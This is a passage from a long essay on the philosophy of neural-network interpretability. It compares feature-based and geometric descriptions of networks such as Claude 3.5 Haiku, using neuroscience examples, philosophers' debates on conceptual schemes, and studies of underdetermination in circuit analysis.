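They then changed the network itself. To change the connection from node j to node i, they added a multiple of qᵢqⱼᵀ to W, where qᵢ and qⱼ are the two nodes' patterns. For example, if qⱼ is (0.6, 0.8, 0) and qᵢ is (0, 0, 1), the connections from neurons 1 and 2 to neuron 3 change in the ratio 0.6 to 0.8, and no others change. They predicted that weakening the inhibition from the motion cue to the colour nodes would let colour influence the network's responses when its task was to judge motion, and it did. As they also predicted, weakening the connection from "red" to "right"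 made "right" responses rarer when the network was judging colour.

Training 200 networks from different random starts produced three groups of latent circuits. The groups differed in how evenly they treated the two cues and the stimuli, but all of them suppressed the irrelevant information. Langdon and Engel also found in their networks a mechanism that earlier researchers had described only in terms of dynamics and that had seemed to work without suppression. They regard the earlier account as a local description of the same circuit, so the two seemingly rival explanations are compatible.

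The method also changed the interpretation of recordings from 727 prefrontal neurons in one monkey and 574 in another, made during this task. Earlier analyses had found that irrelevant colour or motion was represented almost as strongly as relevant information. Using the latent circuit, Langdon and Engel found patterns in which the irrelevant information was suppressed, though less so on trials where the monkey made a mistake. When they removed the connections between nodes from their model, most of the suppression disappeared, and the results resembled those of the earlier analyses.

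Both kinds of pattern are in the data. To test which affects behaviour, Langdon and Engel returned to an artificial network and trained a decoder to read the direction of motion from its activity. The decoder detected a strong signal even when motion was irrelevant, but stimulating the network along the decoder's direction hardly changed its choices. Equally strong stimulation along the latent circuit's motion direction did change them. A decoder can therefore accurately read information that the network barely uses.

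These results have limits. Langdon and Engel used their knowledge of the task to choose the eight nodes, and they couldn't test the mechanism by changing connections in the monkeys' brains. The latent circuit's patterns also accounted for only 11% and 7% of the variance in the monkeys' neural activity.

Barack and Krakauer could claim this work as a success because the nodes are directions in a space, and so could a Sherringtonian, because the explanation depends on which node inhibits which. It is probably closest to the feature circuits that researchers trace in language models, where the parts are also directions with connections between them. Manoogian, Pal and colleagues (2026) continue the programme in *Unifying neural population dynamics, manifold geometry, and circuit structure*, but it hasn't ended the disagreement. *Model Predictive Control on the Neural Manifold* notes that researchers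 still dispute whether manifolds are only descriptive tools or reveal something more fundamental.

### The fruit fly's compass

Neuroscientists know both the geometry and the wiring behind the fruit fly's sense of direction. A doughnut-shaped part of the fly's brain contains compass neurons arranged in a circle. Only a few neighbouring neurons are active at a time, and this bump of activity moves around the circle as the fly turns. *Angular velocity integration in a fly heading circuit* reports that the bump follows the fly's heading even in darkness.

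Theorists proposed the ring attractor as an explanation more than 20 years before anatomists confirmed it in the fly. Compass neurons with similar preferred headings excite each other, which keeps the bump active without any input. Inhibition across the whole ring prevents a second bump. Two other groups of neurons receive signals from the compass neurons and send them back slightly further round, one group clockwise and the other anticlockwise. When the fly turns, one group becomes more active and moves the bump around the ring.

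Kim, Rouault and colleagues (2017), in *Ring attractor dynamics in the Drosophila central brain*, used light to create an artificial bump of activity in the fly's ring circuit. The original bump faded and the circuit maintained the new one. The ring can't represent north and southwest at the same time, to use the example from the Simons Foundation's *In Fruit Fly Brain, A Ring for Navigation* (2017).

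In the fly, the neurons that track head direction are arranged in a ring, and their activity also forms a ring in state space. In mice, these neurons are scattered, yet Langdon and colleagues report that their activity still forms a ring, whether the animal is awake or asleep. The geometric description therefore applies to both animals, but the circuit that produces the ring is so far known in detail only in the fly.

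Geometry also helps researchers interpret the fly's wiring diagram. According to *Graph embeddings for identifying symmetries in Connectomes*, the table of connections between compass neurons and the neurons that shift the bump shows a rotational pattern only when researchers sort the neurons by preferred heading.

The fly has so few compass neurons that theorists would expect them to represent only a limited set of headings, and the bump of activity to drift to the nearest one whenever the fly stopped. Noorman, Hulse and colleagues looked for this drift in flies walking on a ball in darkness (*Maintaining and updating accurate internal representations of continuous variables*, 2024). They found no sign that the bump settled at particular headings more often than others, and it usually stayed close to where it was when the fly stopped.

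They then showed mathematically that a network of just four neurons can hold any heading. Let the neurons prefer north, east, south and west. For a heading between north and east, only those two neurons are active. In Noorman and colleagues' equations, the difference D between their activities changes at a rate of

(J/4 − 1) × D / τ

where J is the strength of the part of the connections that depends on heading, and τ is a time constant. If J is exactly 4, the difference doesn't change, so every mixture of north and east is stable. The same is true of the other three pairs, and together the four stretches form a complete ring. If J is 3.6, the difference fades until the two neurons are equally active, which means northeast. The network can then hold only four headings, halfway between the neurons' preferred ones.

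A few discrete neurons can produce a truly continuous ring, but a 10% change in connection strength can break it into four separate states. Larger networks tolerate more error and noise. It's unclear whether the fly relies on such precise tuning or some other property of its neurons keeps the bump in place.

The ring of states explains what the compass can represent: one heading at a time, including headings between those that individual neurons prefer. The wiring explains why those states are stable and how a turn moves the bump from one to the next. It can also be used to predict what will happen if someone strengthens a connection or stimulates a group of neurons. A list of the neurons' preferred headings would support neither the explanation nor the predictions, because the list is the same whether J is 4 or 3.6.

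### Symbols and continuous activity

Cognitive scientists had a related dispute in the 1980s, but the discrete elements were symbols, such as words or concepts, instead of neurons. In 1988, the philosopher Jerry Fodor and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn argued that thought must consist of symbols that combine according to rules. They pointed out that anyone who can think "John loves the girl" can also think "the girl loves John". A symbol system explains this easily because both thoughts have the same parts and structure. Neural networks don't guarantee it, because a network could have a unit for one thought and none for the other. It could instead have units for "John", "loves" and "girl", but then the same three units would be active for both thoughts.

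Fodor and Pylyshyn concluded that a neural network can't explain this ability unless it contains structured symbols, and that a network with such symbols merely implements a symbol system, as a computer's transistors implement a program. The symbols would then explain the thinking, and the network would explain only how the brain carries it out.

The same year, the cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky argued instead that a concept is a pattern of activity over many units, and that the exact laws of cognition are the continuous equations governing those units. In his view, symbols and rules are useful approximations, much as Newton's physics approximates quantum physics. These approximations fail in some situations, and only the continuous equations explain when.

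To answer the problem about John and the girl, Smolensky proposed combining words with roles by multiplication. Let John be (1, 0) and the girl (0, 1), and let the roles of lover and loved also be (1, 0) and (0, 1). Multiply each coordinate of a word by each coordinate of its role, then add the results for the two words:

| Thought | Sum of the words alone | Sum of words multiplied by roles |
|---|---|---|
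| John loves the girl | (1, 1) | (1, 0, 0, 1) |
| The girl loves John | (1, 1) | (0, 1, 1, 0) |

The two thoughts now have different activations, so a later layer can recover who loves whom. The recovery is exact because the role directions are perpendicular. If they had a cosine similarity of 0.2, a simple readout of the lover in "John loves the girl" would give John plus 0.2 of the girl. This is the same interference that superposition produces in artificial networks, and it shows how symbols could approximately describe continuous activity.

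Fodor and Brian McLaughlin replied in 1990 that this doesn't make the parts real. The word "John" is physically present in a written sentence that contains it, but in Smolensky's sum only the total activity is present. They argued that a part which exists only in a mathematical decomposition can't cause anything. They also objected that a network doesn't have to be built this way, so the proposal doesn't explain why people who can think one of the thoughts can always think the other.

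The objection about causes is less convincing now that researchers can change one direction in a network without changing the rest. When Langdon and Engel altered the connection between two patterns, the network's choices changed as predicted, although neither pattern was a single neuron. The objection about guarantees is still somewhat convincing. Language models routinely keep track of who did what to whom, but a network's design alone doesn't explain why it learned to, so the explanation has to include its training.

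### Four possible relations

These disputes offer four ways to relate a discrete description to a continuous one, and each could be wrong in a particular case.

| Relation | Claim | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Implementation (Fodor and Pylyshyn) | Discrete symbols explain thought, and the network only carries it out | Errors that the continuous activity predicts and the symbols don't |
| Approximation (Smolensky) | The continuous laws are exact, and the symbols are roughly right | Discrete rules that hold even where the continuous laws predict exceptions |
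| Ranking (Barack and Krakauer) | Spaces explain cognition, and neurons explain the spaces | Changes in wiring that alter behaviour in ways the space doesn't predict |
| Integration (Langdon and colleagues) | A manifold and the connections that produce it belong in one explanation | A manifold with no simple structure in the connections behind it |

Integration has the best experimental support, but mostly from the fly and small artificial networks. Langdon and colleagues say it's unknown whether simple manifolds always come from simple connections. Barack, Krakauer and Engel came together at a 2023 CCN workshop, *Reconciling the dichotomy between Sherringtonian and Hopfieldian views on neural computations*. The workshop left open whether the two views would merge, one would absorb the other, or both would remain as complementary perspectives.

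The level of the discrete elements varies across the four relations. Fodor and Pylyshyn's symbols are above the continuous activity that implements them, while Sherringtonian neurons are below the activity they produce. Features in a language model resemble both, because a feature for "Tuesday" has a meaning, like a symbol, and connections to other features, like a neuron. A researcher who says that features are more basic than geometry could therefore mean either that the geometry implements them or that they produce the geometry, and these claims need different evidence.

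## How does philosophy of science treat competing schemes of categories?

Gurnee and colleagues described Claude 3.5 Haiku's representation of character count both as ten features and as one curve, and the two descriptions agree about nearly every activation. More measurements may therefore not settle whether the model really contains the features or the curve. The descriptions differ in their categorial scheme, the most general kinds of thing each allows, and philosophers disagree about whether there is a right answer when such schemes compete.

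According to the philosopher Stephan Körner's *Categorial Frameworks* (1970), such a scheme divides things into a few highest kinds, each with principles for what a thing must be like to belong to it and what makes two of its members distinct. In the first description of Haiku, a feature must have a direction and a strength, and features with different directions are distinct, so there are ten features. In the second, the basic things are positions on a curve, and any distance between two positions makes them distinct, so the curve does not divide naturally into any particular number of parts.

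Körner also argued that nobody can prove a scheme to be the only one possible. We could compare it with raw experience only if we had experience that no scheme had already organised, and with all its competitors only if we had a complete list of them. Studying the scheme from the inside reveals only how it works. Interpretability researchers come a little closer to having raw material for the first comparison, because an activation is a list of numbers that nobody has yet sorted into features or curves. But they also lack a complete list of competitors, since they keep proposing new candidates, such as blocks and components of the weights.

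### Carnap and Quine on frameworks

Rudolf Carnap (1950), in *Empiricism, semantics, and ontology*, asked what people mean when they ask whether numbers exist. To talk about numbers, they must first adopt a framework, a set of rules for using words such as "five" and "number". They can then answer "Is there a prime number greater than a hundred?" by logic. In the framework of everyday things, they can look to see whether there is a piece of paper on the desk. Carnap called questions asked within a framework internal questions.

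An external question is about whether numbers, or things, are real as a whole. Carnap thought that philosophers had never given such questions a clear meaning. In his view, calling something real in science means that it has a place in the framework, which makes no sense for the framework itself. People can still decide whether to adopt the framework, but this is a practical choice based on efficiency, fruitfulness and simplicity. Carnap added that a framework's success is a reason to use it but not evidence that its entities are real.

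By this standard, "Which features are active at 42 characters?" is an internal question, and the answer is two neighbouring ones. "Does Haiku really contain features, or a curve?" is an external question, and researchers should use whichever description saves them work. Fel and colleagues found that blocks give shorter descriptions of image activations than single directions do. On Carnap's view, this is a reason to talk about blocks but not evidence that the network consists of them.

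W. V. Quine objected in 1951 that Carnap's line between internal and external questions depends on notation. If a language has special variables for numbers, "Are there numbers?" is about everything those variables cover, so it looks external. If the language has one sort of variable for everything, the same question is about whether some of those things are numbers, so it looks internal, like "Are there black swans?" Quine also rejected Carnap's distinction between statements that are true because of their meaning and statements that are true because of the facts. Without that distinction, scientists adopt a framework as they adopt any theory, and simplicity counts as evidence for both.

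Bird (2003), in *Carnap's internal and external questions*, says most philosophers think Quine won his argument with Carnap, but argues that Quine's criticisms leave Carnap's central points untouched. What Carnap meant by a framework is also unsettled. Broughton (2021), in *Carnapian frameworks*, discusses Eklund's proposal that a framework is just a natural language, such as English.

For neural networks, Quine's objection seems right. Researchers on both sides already share the language of linear algebra, in which a feature is a vector and a curve is a set of vectors. They agree that both exist in that sense but disagree about which vectors or sets of vectors the network computes with, which looks like an ordinary scientific question. If Quine is right, the fact that one rotation can replace a table of 100 connections in Haiku's boundary heads is some evidence for the curve.

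### Putnam's three objects

Hilary Putnam argued that even the number of things in the world depends on the scheme. Imagine a world that contains three individuals, a, b and c. One logician counts three objects. Another believes that any objects together make up a further object, their sum, and counts seven:

a, b, c, a+b, a+c, b+c, a+b+c

Putnam held that both logicians are right, because "object" has more than one legitimate use and nothing about the world makes one use more correct than another. He called this view conceptual relativity.

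The obvious reply is that the logicians don't disagree. Both can accept that there are exactly three objects without smaller parts, and they differ only in how they use the word "object". Other philosophers reply that sums either exist or don't, regardless of what anyone finds convenient, so one of the logicians is wrong about how many objects there are.

Counting features raises the same difficulty. Haiku has ten features for the character count, but if every combination of them were also a feature, it would have 2¹⁰ − 1 = 1,023. On Putnam's view, "ten" and "one" can both be correct answers to how many things represent the count. That seems reasonable, but only the number depends on the way of counting. The average activations for 42 and 43 characters are the same distance apart under any of them. Researchers can also test whether a network uses a combination such as "blue square" separately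 from "blue" and "square".

### Translation and Davidson's objection

Donald Davidson (1973), in *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme*, argued that nobody has made sense of the idea of rival schemes. He proposed that two people have different schemes only if they can't translate each other's languages. If they can, they share a scheme but use different vocabularies.

Suppose we meet beings whose language we can't translate at all. To regard their sounds as speech, we have to credit them with detailed beliefs and intentions, which we can hardly do without translating some of what they say. So we would have no good reason to think they were speaking. If we can translate some of their sentences but not others, we can do so only by assuming that they agree with us about most things. When a difference remains, nothing forces us to call it a difference in concepts rather than a difference of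 opinion.

Davidson also pointed out that people who describe an alien scheme do so in their own language. The linguist Benjamin Lee Whorf, for example, used English to explain his claim that the Hopi language embodied a different metaphysics. Different points of view make sense, Davidson wrote, "only if there is a common coordinate system on which to plot them".

Researchers plot both features and curves in activation space, so the two literally share a coordinate system. On Davidson's view, people who prefer ten features and people who prefer one curve share a conceptual scheme, and can disagree only about the activations or about which words to use.

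However, Davidson's test works best when translation is possible in both directions or in neither, and he explicitly sets aside asymmetrical cases. Neural networks provide one, because researchers can calculate distances from a list of features but can't recover the list from the distances without an extra assumption. It would be odd to say that the two descriptions belong to one scheme when the distances leave out information that the list contains.

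Philosophers have also raised more general objections to Davidson's argument. *In defence of a Dogma* (2004) accepts for the sake of argument that every language is translatable, but still offers examples of alternative schemes. *Conceptual Schemes and Conceptual Relativism* (2009) objects that Davidson treats every distinction between a scheme and its content as the one inherited from Kant, in which concepts organise raw experience. Others have accepted Davidson's argument and used it against Putnam. Evan Thompson, in *Is Internal Realism a Philosophy of Scheme and Content?*, argues that Putnam's position is unsatisfactory because it depends on the idea Davidson attacked.

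### Kuhn's taxonomies

One of Davidson's main targets was the historian Thomas Kuhn, who had argued that theories from before and after a scientific revolution are incommensurable, meaning that no neutral language can express both. Davidson remarked that Kuhn explained pre-revolutionary science well in modern terms.

From the 1980s on, Kuhn replied that explaining a language is different from translating it. A historian can learn to use an old term, as a child would, and still find no modern equivalent. Kuhn traced this failure of translation to small groups of words for kinds of things. In a working taxonomy, two kinds can't share members unless one contains the other. For example, all dogs are mammals, and no dogs are cats. Before Copernicus, astronomers counted the Sun and the Moon as planets, but not the Earth. Their planets and ours both include Mars, but neither group contains the other,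 so we can't simply add their word to our list of kinds.

The word "feature" has a similar history in interpretability. The essay *Why AI research needs the philosophy of science*, by elsiejang1, reports an analysis by Lee Sharkey, who uses Kuhn's earlier ideas to divide the field's history into "waves". In the first wave, a feature was what a single neuron detected, and in the second it was a direction in activation space. In the third wave, which Sharkey thinks may be starting, the basic units are mechanisms in the weights, and features are only the properties of inputs that trigger those mechanisms. A reader who assumed that "feature" meant the same thing throughout would misunderstand much of this work.

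Haiku also has categories whose overlap violates Kuhn's rule. One of its features responds about 20 to 45 characters into a line, but mostly on wide lines. The category "30 characters into the line" includes narrow lines as well as wide ones, and the feature also responds at many other positions, so neither category contains the other. Researchers can describe both by adding line width as a second coordinate, so the overlap hardly makes them incommensurable.

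Kuhn's rule is also doubtful in general. "Insect" and "parasite" overlap, because fleas are both, while bees are only insects and tapeworms are only parasites. Biologists use both words without difficulty. Kuhn's work is more useful here as a warning that terms can change meaning than as a reason to think researchers who prefer features can't understand those who prefer curves.

### Two theories or one theory twice?

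Philosophers of science may call two theories equivalent, meaning that they are one theory in two forms, when each can be translated into the other. The weakest standard of equivalence requires only the same predictions. A stronger one requires a translation in each direction, and translating something there and back must return the original.

The standard disputed example is classical mechanics, which physicists formulate in two ways. Take a weight of mass 1 on a spring of stiffness 1. Lagrangian mechanics describes it by its position x and velocity v, and summarises its behaviour in the function

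L = ½v² − ½x²

Hamiltonian mechanics uses the position and the momentum p. To translate, define p as the rate at which L changes with v, which here is simply v, and let H = pv − L. The result is

H = ½p² + ½x²

The Lagrangian rule gives one equation, in which the acceleration equals −x. The Hamiltonian rules give two, in which the rate of change of x equals p and the rate of change of p equals −x. Combining them gives the first equation again, so the weight oscillates in the same way under both.

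The translation doesn't always work. If L were xv − ½x², then p would equal x at every velocity, so p would not determine v. Physicists need additional rules for such cases. Even when the translation works, philosophers disagree about what follows. In 2009, Jill North argued that the Hamiltonian form assumes less mathematical structure and therefore describes the world more accurately. Erik Curiel later argued that classical mechanics is really Lagrangian. Thomas Barrett showed in 2019 that the answer depends on which version of each formulation one compares.

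Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, mention this pair as theories that posit different entities but make identical predictions. This takes one side of the dispute, since if the formulations are equivalent, they are a single theory rather than two that the evidence cannot distinguish.

Calling features and curves two descriptions of the same object implies that they are equivalent. By the stronger standard of equivalence, this is nearly true for the average activation at each count, because the ten features reconstruct Haiku's curve almost exactly. It holds less well for single activations, where the features also carry information about line width.

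North's argument also gives a reason to check whether the description with less structure omits anything the network's computation depends on. A table of distances omits the neurons' axes. These axes are surplus structure if the next step is only a weighted sum, but not if it is a ReLU.

### Natural kinds

The philosopher Theodore Sider thinks that the world has a structure of its own and that a good scheme of categories matches it. In *Writing the Book of the World* (2011), he imagines people who have no words for red and blue, but have words like "bred", which applies to blue things on one side of an arbitrary line and red things on the other. Everything these people say could be true, and they would still be missing something about how the world divides. Sider argues that we should believe in the structure that our best theories use, meaning theories that are simple and explain a great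 deal.

Simplicity, however, depends on which terms count as basic. David Lewis made the point in 1983 with an invented predicate, F, that applies to everything if some complicated theory is true and to nothing otherwise. "Everything is F" then expresses the whole theory in three words. To rule this out, we have to say that F isn't a natural term, but simplicity was supposed to be how we identified the natural terms. The bit counts that favoured blocks in image models have a mild form of this weakness, because the counting starts from a given list of blocks.

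It is also unclear which description of a network Sider should prefer. Describing the boundary heads' step as a rotation seems to match its structure well, which favours the curve. But Sider's claims are mainly about the most fundamental level, which for a neural network would be its arithmetic, or even the physics of the chips that perform it. Neither the ten features nor the curve would appear at that level.

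John Dupré defends nearly the opposite view, which he calls promiscuous realism. Traditional botanists put onions and garlic in the lily family, while gardeners and cooks don't call them lilies. Dupré thinks both groups can be right, because there are many real similarities between plants and people with different purposes pick out different ones. Critics ask what would make a classification wrong. A reasonable answer is that members of a real kind must have more in common than the property used to pick them out, which rules out a category such as things bought on a Tuesday.

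Llama's features for years fit Dupré's view well, since 1907 belongs with 1903 by decade and with 1927 by final digit. Neither grouping is arbitrary, and accepting one doesn't require rejecting the other. For Dupré, ten features and one curve could both be real in the same sense, provided that each groups activations that also behave alike in some other way. This condition rules out many possible lists of features, including some that an SAE might produce. Whether a full explanation should include both the features and the curve is a separate question.

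*Bridging Philosophy and Machine Learning* (Culcu, 2025) offers some evidence about which of these views machine learning researchers hold. It classified five influential papers by their assumptions. Three treated the structures in networks as constructions that depend on the model and its training, and none treated them as independently real. One person did all the coding, and several of the papers are general discussions of interpretability, so this is weak evidence about researchers who look for circuits.

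### Underdetermination when nothing is hidden

Evidence underdetermines a choice between theories if it fits more than one of them. In Newton's physics, for example, no experiment can reveal whether the whole universe is at rest or moving at a constant speed. Scientists usually attribute underdetermination to limits on what they can observe. In a neural network, researchers can record every activation and change any weight, but they can still be unable to tell which algorithm the network follows.

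Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, connect this problem with an argument about computers that Putnam made in 1988 and John Searle in 1992. They argued that almost any object runs almost any program if any matching between physical states and the program's steps will do. Searle's example was a wall that runs a word processor. The usual response is to require that the object also react to interference as the program would.

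This demand can distinguish two algorithms that give identical answers. Suppose the task is to say whether two pairs of objects are alike, meaning that the objects match within both pairs or within neither. Algorithm 1 records whether each pair matches and compares the two records. Algorithm 2 also records whether the first pair matches, but ignores that record and works out the answer directly from all four objects. If we overwrite the first pair's record with its opposite, only Algorithm 1's answer changes.

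But the two algorithms store the same information. In Algorithm 2, the second pair matches exactly when the first record is "match" and the answer is "yes", or the first record is "no match" and the answer is "no". Geiger and colleagues show that if we can change both the first record and the rule that produces the answer, we can make Algorithm 2 react just as Algorithm 1 does, so whether the algorithms differ depends on which interventions we allow.

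Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* how far this can go in neural networks. Researchers often test whether a network implements an algorithm by running it on two inputs and copying the value of one variable, such as "the first pair matches", from one run to the other. They then check whether the output changes as it would under the algorithm. Because the variable may not have its own neurons, they first train an alignment map, which converts the activation into new coordinates and back without losing information. This map is usually a rotation.

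If the map can be arbitrarily complicated, any algorithm for the task passes the test in any network that solves the task. The proof assumes that the possible inputs are countable, that no two of them produce the same activation, and that every layer can lead to every output. It also assumes that the algorithm's steps fit into the network's sequence of layers. Because each input has a distinct activation, the map can work like a look-up table, which identifies the input and supplies an activation that gives the required output.

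The experiments were even more discouraging than the theorem, because an algorithm could fit networks that couldn't do the task. Sutter and colleagues used sentences in which one of two people gives something to the other, and the model has to name the recipient. With a flexible enough map, an algorithm for this task perfectly fitted Pythia models with random weights. The largest model they tested began to learn the task only after about 3,000 training steps, yet an eight-layer map achieved a nearly perfect fit throughout training. When the map was restricted to rotations, the fit followed the model's ability much more closely.

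The non-linear representation dilemma is about which maps researchers should allow. If they allow only linear maps, such as rotations, they assume in advance how networks store information. If they allow every map, the test can't fail.

The dilemma is less serious for curves because a rotation can isolate the plane that contains the circle of weekdays, or the six-dimensional subspace that contains Haiku's curve, and researchers can replace everything in that subspace at once. Geiger and colleagues wrote that they knew of no variable in a pretrained large language model that requires a nonlinear map, and they counted the circles that Engels and colleagues found as linear features with more than one dimension. The dilemma returns if someone uses a flexible map to straighten a curve into a single number and then presents a successful intervention as proof that the network uses that number.

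### Many circuits for one behaviour

Méloux and colleagues asked whether the usual tests identify only one explanation even in a network small enough to search completely. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute exclusive-or. They then tested every possible circuit by deleting the rest of the network and checking the answers the circuit gave.

Researchers found 85 circuits that worked perfectly. Each neuron in a circuit should correspond to a logical operation, such as "and" or "or", but each circuit had on average about 536 consistent ways to assign the operations, for a total of over 45,000 explanations. Starting from an algorithm and looking for where it was located in the network didn't produce a single explanation either, because two candidate algorithms both passed the intervention test perfectly, in 159 different ways.

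The number of explanations rose steeply with network size. With two neurons in each hidden layer, the median network had 38 explanations of the first type, and with five it had 910,000. Training a network on several tasks at once reduced the number, perhaps because less of the network was idle, but the effect levelled off at four tasks. Choosing the circuit with the fewest parts didn't narrow the explanations to one, and Méloux and colleagues doubt that one extra neuron is a good reason to reject a different explanation.

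Some of these explanations may not compete. If a network contains two circuits that can each perform the task alone, the intact network may use both. The 536 interpretations of one circuit are harder to reconcile, since they assign different operations to the same neurons.

Larger networks are much harder to search, but Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, found the same kind of redundancy in language models with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters. The study built on an example from Goodfire, in which a model answered a riddle about *The Lion King* with "Scar", but answered "Simba" after researchers removed 18 neurons. Yavuz used similar two-step questions, selected 12 neurons for each, and replaced their activations with ones from the first step alone. This usually changed the answer to the intermediate one, such as "Simba". Yavuz then tested all 4,096 subsets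 of the 12 neurons to find how many were necessary.

Often a few neurons were enough. In 17 of the 28 cases where the full group changed the model's preferred answer, two subsets with no neurons in common could each change it alone. Such pairs existed in 13 of the 15 cases where the model had been unsure of its answer and in 4 of the 13 where it had been confident. However, Yavuz chose the cutoff between unsure and confident after seeing some of the results. So a statement such as "these 18 neurons store the answer" may also be true of several other groups.

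The researcher's choices add to the problem. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) reports that defensible changes to an analysis lead to different circuits, which are not functionally interchangeable. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that exact agreement between a network and an algorithm under interventions need not show where the network represents each variable.

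### Restrictions that restore a test

Geiger and colleagues accept that, in a thin sense, a network implements every algorithm that some map can fit to it, but they think a good explanation has to do more, including predicting what happens with new inputs. If a child compares pairs of shapes and faces by Algorithm 1, the child should also be able to compare pairs of arrows, whereas a look-up table of old cases gives no prediction about arrows.

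Sutter and colleagues' own results support this restriction. Their flexible map failed on sentences with names that weren't in its training data. Their random networks provide a second check. If a map fits an untrained network as well as a trained one, the fit is not evidence of anything the trained network has learned.

Limiting the map to linear functions also helps, but it isn't enough. Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Parasite Features*, show that a linear map can join two unrelated directions and make them look like one feature. Suppose a model stores the gender of a sentence's subject as −2 for "man" and 2 for "woman". It stores grammatical number separately, as −1 for singular and 1 for plural, and uses only this second value to choose between "is" and "are". The two sentences then have these activations:

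- "The man": (−2, −1)
- "The woman": (2, −1)

If we rotate the axes by 45 degrees and copy the coordinate along the diagonal from the second sentence to the first, both of the first sentence's values increase by 2. This moves it to (0, 1), where the model predicts "are". Copying in the other direction leaves the verb singular. These are the results we would see if the model made verbs plural after feminine subjects, although the model does not follow that rule.

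They found such a feature in Pythia-1b with a map only slightly more flexible than a rotation. They also found one that could have misled a careful researcher. In Llama-3.1-8B, a two-dimensional subspace seemed to store whether to carry a one when adding two-digit numbers, and changing it altered the tens digit as expected. But when they removed the subspace, the model's accuracy at addition fell only from 99.1% to 98.8%. If the model had relied on it to carry, removing it should have lowered accuracy far more, although language models can sometimes compensate for missing parts.

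It therefore helps to test removal as well as replacement, and to map how the output changes across the whole subspace. With a real feature, such as grammatical number, the activations of singular sentences lie in the region that produces singular verbs, whereas with the parasites, the direction that separated the inputs was perpendicular to the one that changed the output.

Yavuz's study shows that removal experiments need their own control. In a smaller model that answered questions about capital cities, setting 12 selected neurons to zero reduced the model's preference for the right answer by 27%, while removing random neurons did almost nothing. But replacing the 12 neurons' values with those from questions about other cities had no effect. Each neuron's activity was nearly the same for every question, so the model depended on these neurons but did not use them to store the city.

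These restrictions apply to both features and curves. Haiku's character count passes the removal and replacement tests in both descriptions, but Todd and colleagues' ideal helix for Llama fitted poorly once they extended the range of counts. Researchers could test the ten features in a comparable way by measuring their tuning curves on ordinary prose and using those curves to predict where the model breaks lines in source code.

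## Does a full explanation need both descriptions?

Suppose both descriptions of Claude 3.5 Haiku's character count pass every test, so that researchers can predict the model's line breaks from either the ten features or the curve. Whether a full explanation needs both descriptions depends on what an explanation has to contain. Philosophers of science have several theories of explanation, and these lead to different answers.

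### Parts, activities and organisation

Mechanists think we explain why something happens by showing how it happens. *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI* (Rabiza, 2024) applies this theory to neural networks. A mechanism consists of entities (its parts), activities (what the parts do) and an organisation that lets them produce a behaviour together. Scientists look for mechanisms by breaking a behaviour into smaller jobs and working out which part does each one.

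The curve detectors in InceptionV1 are a good example. *Explaining AI Through Mechanistic Interpretability* (Kästner and Crook, 2024) describes how Olah's team studied them. The researchers generated images that strongly activated each neuron, sorted the neurons into families, and traced their connections back to the input. They used artificial curves with different colours and fills to rule out that the neurons detected particular curved objects. Finally, they set the weights of a new curve-detecting circuit by hand, and it responded to the same images much as the original did.

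Kästner and Crook conclude that researchers need to coordinate many methods, because each picks up only one kind of information. An EEG, for example, measures electrical potentials but not the structure of the brain. This is a good reason to use both SAEs and distance plots during research, but it doesn't settle what belongs in the finished explanation. A biologist may need both a microscope and a centrifuge to understand a cell, but the explanation of how the cell works doesn't have to mention either.

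Can a curve in activation space be part of a mechanism? Kaplan and Craver (2011), in *The Explanatory Force of Dynamical and Mathematical Models in Neuroscience*, argue that a mathematical model in neuroscience explains something only if its elements plausibly map onto parts of the mechanism. Otherwise, it just redescribes what happens. One of their examples is a formula that fits a visual neuron's response to light by subtracting a wide bell curve from a narrow one. On their view, the formula explains the response only if the two curves correspond to something in the visual system.

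Haiku's curve seems to meet this requirement. Its positions correspond to activations, and the rotation that lines up character counts with line widths corresponds to the matrices of particular attention heads. The ideal helix that Todd and colleagues defined for Llama meets it less well, because the real curve didn't make the second turn. So mechanists can include geometry without treating it as a separate ingredient, since they can regard the curve as part of how the mechanism is organised.

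Ross (2015), in *Dynamical Models and Explanation*, disputes Kaplan and Craver's requirement. Some neurons with different molecular machinery fire in the same pattern, and mathematicians can show that detailed models of these neurons all reduce to one simple model. The simple model explains why the neurons behave alike, although its variables don't correspond to the parts of any one of them. This explanation works because it leaves detail out, whereas Kaplan and Craver claim that models explain more as they include more relevant detail. The ring of head-direction activity in flies and mice may be a similar case. The two animals' neurons are arranged differently, so what they share is easier to describe as a shape than as a list of parts.

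### Explanation by structure alone

Explanations often use mathematics only to represent causes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mathematical Explanation* gives the example of explaining why Halley's comet takes about 75 years to complete an orbit. The controversial cases are those in which the mathematics itself seems to be explanatory.

Lange (2013), in *What Makes a Scientific Explanation Distinctively Mathematical?*, gives the example of a mother who fails to divide 23 strawberries evenly among three children without cutting any, because 23 isn't divisible by 3. In the same way, nobody could cross each bridge in eighteenth-century Königsberg exactly once in a single walk. Walkers leave an area of land as often as they enter it, except where they start or finish, so such a walk is possible only if at most two areas have an odd number of bridges. Königsberg had four such areas,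 one with five bridges and the others with three each.

According to Lange, such explanations are not causal, even when they mention causes. They explain an outcome by showing that it was unavoidable in a stronger sense than ordinary causal laws could make it. Philippe Huneman similarly defends topological explanations, in which a system's pattern of connections explains a property such as its ability to survive losing some of its parts.

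The interference between Haiku's character counts has an explanation of this kind. If counts at least 20 characters apart had to be perpendicular, the counts 1, 21, 41, 61, 81, 101, 121 and 141 would need eight perpendicular directions. The count subspace has six dimensions, so it has room for only six. Some interference is unavoidable, however the network was trained and whichever neurons it uses.

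A list of ten features would show the interference without showing that it had to occur. But the mathematical explanation assumes that Haiku uses only about six dimensions for the count. Explaining why it does requires a causal account of training.

In *The Directionality of Distinctively Mathematical Explanations*, Craver and Povich object that Lange's account doesn't explain why these explanations work in only one direction. If the mother divides her strawberries evenly, it follows just as strictly that she didn't have 23, but her success doesn't explain how many she had. Similarly, eight perpendicular directions in a layer would prove that it had more than six dimensions without explaining why. They think Lange has to add something other than mathematics to get the direction right. This seems correct, but the explanation of the interference still holds. It runs from the dimensions to the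 overlap because the size of the subspace limits how the counts can be arranged.

### Control and compression

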